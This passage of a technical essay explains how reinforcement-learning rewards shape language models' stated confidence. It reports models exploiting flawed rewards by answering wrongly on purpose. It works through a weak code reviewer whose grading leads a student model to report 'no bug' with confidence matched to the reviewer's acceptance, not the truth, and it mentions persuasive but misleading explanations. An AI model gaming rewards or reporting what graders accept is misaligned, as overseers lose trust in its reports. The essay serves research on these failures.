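Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the more harmless of two replies, using 4,000 examples labelled by a smaller supervisor model. Larger students were more accurate but tended to have a larger expected calibration error (ECE). For a given student, ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor got bigger. The researchers see this as a trade-off. The smallest supervisors were well calibrated, but the student disagreed with them a lot, while larger supervisors were closer to the student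 but less well calibrated.

Longer training made the students' accuracy and calibration more like their supervisors'. The smallest Pythia model had the lowest accuracy of its family and the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.049. As its students made more passes through its labels, their accuracy fell and their calibration improved, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have thought the extra training was helping. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, eventually became less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model.

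These supervisors were well calibrated because they had been trained on true answers with a proper loss. Nothing similar keeps human reviewers' judgements close to the truth on bugs they can't see.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers now do much of their fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where a grader marks the model's answers. This tends to damage calibration even when the marks are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) shows that, on multiple-choice exam questions, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right before the fine-tuning that made it an assistant, but matched much less well afterwards. Damani and colleagues cite the report as evidence that standard reinforcement learning erodes calibration.

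Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace part of the problem to grading that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance. They found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way, and developers choose models partly by these scores. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

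The classic remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often when the penalty was higher, but still far too rarely. They report that at the 75% and 90% thresholds, every model would have scored higher by declining every question.

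Some leading models now rarely guess. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. On the firm's leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have a rate of 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

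So a model can be capable without guessing. But a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is calibrated, or even that it knows much. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to a model with about a billion parameters. A model that always declined would have a rate of 0. The rate also records only whether a model answered, so it's the same whether the model was 51% or 99% sure.

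### Paying for stated confidence

A more direct approach is to have the model state its confidence and score that number. Damani and colleagues used the reward

1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong, minus (stated confidence − 1 or 0)².

Suppose an answer has probability c of being right. The Brier term is proper, so the best confidence to state is c. The expected reward is then

c − c(1 − c) = c².

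Since c² rises with c, the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. The reward therefore encourages both accuracy and calibration.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. With a reward for correctness alone, the model reached 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. With the Brier term, it reached 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On maths, accuracy was almost unchanged (72.9% and 72.7%), while ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the model to analyse its own uncertainty accounts for little of this improvement, since the same request lowered the ECE of the HotpotQA model trained only for correctness from 0.37 to just 0.34.

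Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. They first put a random threshold in each prompt and penalised errors to match. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. They then had the model state a confidence, and calculated the reward it would get at each threshold if it answered only when its confidence met that threshold. Averaging these rewards over all thresholds with equal weight, then rescaling, gives exactly the correctness reward plus the Brier term.

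*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one of its medical examples, the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. Such a list is useful when a doctor should test for more than one disease, and it shows the reader which alternatives the model considered.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

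Not every proper score can be combined with a reward for correctness in this way. The trouble is that the student now chooses the event it is scored on, because it chooses its answer. Take the log loss alone. A student that gives an answer with a 70% chance of being right, and honestly states 0.7, has an expected reward of

0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61.

If the model answers with gibberish and states a confidence of zero, its reward is 0, the highest possible, because it is perfectly calibrated: it correctly predicted that its answer was wrong. The Brier score alone has the same flaw, giving −0.21 for the honest answer and 0 for the gibberish.

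Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An answer with probability c of being right, honestly stated, earns on average

V(c) = c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c).

The reward favors the best answer if V never falls as c rises. When the score is proper, the terms from changing the stated confidence cancel, so the slope of V is f(c) − g(c). This difference never shrinks as c grows, because more confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. It is therefore enough to check the lowest confidence. If a right answer stated with almost no confidence receives at least as much reward as a wrong one stated with the same confidence, the model never gains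 by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues' reward only just passes this test, since an honest attempt and a deliberate error both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the weight of the Brier term makes it fail, because V becomes 2c² − c. This is negative when c is below one half, so a deliberate error then earns more than an honest attempt. Adding 1 point for correctness to the log loss also fails, because gibberish earns more than an honest attempt when c is below about 0.648. A developer can fix the log loss by limiting how low the stated confidence can go and giving the log term a small enough weight.

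Tan and colleagues found that models do exploit this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with five rewards. The first three columns of results are for HotpotQA questions with some of the source text removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 39.4% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
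| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Log loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because a deliberate error improves the model's score only where the model is likely to be wrong anyway. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, even though the model trained for correctness alone could answer a fifth of the hardest questions.

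A flawed reward doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In the BigMath column, the model kept nearly all its accuracy under the doubled Brier term, and Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differ between datasets. A developer could easily test a flawed reward on one dataset, see no problem and then lose accuracy on another.

Rewards that pass the test can still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence, which matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. One reward that Tan and colleagues tried gives a model with stated confidence c a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. Models trained with this reward tended to be less confident than those trained with rewards that penalize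 the two errors more equally. Models trained only for correctness were the most overconfident.

### The weak supervisor as grader

All these results depend on an answer key. If a weak supervisor marks the answers instead, c becomes the probability that the supervisor accepts the answer.

In the code-review example, the student is 90% sure that a program has a bug. Suppose the reviewer inspects the program independently and accepts the student's answer if it matches the reviewer's own verdict. "Bug" is accepted with probability 0.185 and "no bug" with probability 0.815. The best expected rewards are then

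0.185² ≈ 0.03 for "bug" and 0.815² ≈ 0.66 for "no bug".

The student does best by saying there is no bug, with a confidence of 0.815. The table compares this answer with the honest one and two others.

| Answer and stated confidence | Expected reward from an answer key | Expected reward from the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "Bug", 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.48 |
| "Bug", 0.185 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| "No bug", 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
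| "No bug", 0.815 | −0.50 | 0.66 |

The honest answer has the highest reward in the middle column and the lowest in the last. On 1,000 programs like this one, the student would answer "no bug" every time with a confidence of 0.815 and be right about 100 of them. The developer's measurements would still show excellent calibration, because the reviewer would accept 81.5% of the answers, which matches the student's stated confidence.

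Tan and colleagues' conditions don't help, because they ensure that the student gives the answer with the highest c, which here is the answer the supervisor is most likely to accept. Removing the reward for correctness wouldn't make the student honest either. With the Brier score alone, "bug" at 0.185 and "no bug" at 0.815 score the same, and both score lower than gibberish if the student may answer freely and the reviewer rejects gibberish. Asking for several answers, as Puri and colleagues do, would at least get the student to list "bug", but with a confidence of 0.185.

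Random grading errors do much less damage. With the mild supervisor, "bug" earns 0.66² ≈ 0.44 and "no bug" earns 0.34² ≈ 0.12, so the student gives the right answer but understates its confidence. Tan and colleagues mention grading noise as a limitation of their work because it may affect the confidence estimates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of their 2026 paper, point out that language models used as judges sometimes mark wrong answers as correct.

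If the reviewer reads the student's explanation before deciding, the student may be able to reveal the bug by pointing to the faulty line. Answering "bug" then earns more reward once the reviewer accepts it more often than "no bug". But this also rewards misleading explanations that raise acceptance, so the student's confidence would measure how persuasive it expects to be.

### Answers that don't need a supervisor's judgement

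For some questions, a developer can avoid relying on the supervisor's judgement. A program can check the answer to a maths problem against a known solution, or run code and compare its output with the expected output. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. In these cases c is the probability of the event itself, and training rewards the model for stating it honestly.

The forecast has to be about the event that matters, though. Code can pass a set of tests and still have bugs. A forecast of whether anyone will report a bug within a year can be scored unambiguously, but it has the same weakness as Ferro's tornado records, because undiscovered bugs go unreported. It would still be more informative than the reviewer's verdict if users and attackers find many bugs that the reviewer misses.

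Developers could therefore train calibration on checkable questions and hope that it carries over to the rest. Several groups have tested whether it carries over from one kind of question to another. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, applying a Brier loss to the probabilities the model gives to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared several rewards, including that of Damani and colleagues, and proposed a new one. The table shows the ECE on kinds of question that the models weren't trained on.

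| Training and test | Comparison model | Trained to state confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA to six other datasets (Damani and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths to five other datasets (Damani and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Maths to SimpleQA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA to TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B (Li and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Maths to six other datasets, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | 0.48 | 0.17 |

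The comparison model was trained only for correctness in the first, second and last rows, and was the original model in the other two. Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE.

Calibration transfers, but only in part. On SimpleQA, the model answered about 6% of the questions correctly, so a calibration error of 0.46 means that it was still very overconfident. It had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.56 before. Wu and colleagues also tested confidence estimates from the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict the reward. Good calibration on the training task was a poor guide to which method would transfer. On hard maths problems, the critic's estimates had an error of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the model's stated confidence, but on SimpleQA the critic's error was 0.67, compared with 0.46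 for stated confidence.

Lee and Lee got the lowest error in their comparison by also asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning. Their reward penalises this confidence when the answer is wrong, and penalises any gap between it and the model's confidence in the answer when the answer is right. The best confidence to state for the answer is then slightly below the true probability, so the reward is no longer proper. Some of the improvement on unfamiliar questions may come from lowering the confidence of models that were already overconfident. With the plain Brier term, the error for Qwen3-8B was 0.22, still less than half that of the model trained for correctness alone.

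TruthfulQA, with its questions about common misconceptions, comes closest to the case of a weak supervisor. Li and colleagues improved calibration on it for all three models they tested, though errors of 0.20 to 0.35 remained. This is encouraging, but the models may again have read the right answers in pretraining.

None of these experiments tests the most important case, in which the student has learned what mistakes a particular supervisor makes and is then asked questions that only this supervisor can grade. Every training set had an answer key, so "my answer is right" and "the grader will accept my answer" had the same probability. The reward therefore didn't depend on which of the two probabilities the student learned to report, just as easy questions can't distinguish the translator from the simulator. The confidence the student states when the grader is weak will depend on which one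 it learned.

Researchers could test this without waiting for superhuman models. They could train a student model's confidence on maths problems with an answer key, show it many of a code reviewer's verdicts, and then ask it about code containing subtle bugs that they have verified but kept secret. The student would answer "bug" with a confidence near 0.9 if its calibration had transferred, or "no bug" with a confidence near 0.8 if it had learned to predict the reviewer.
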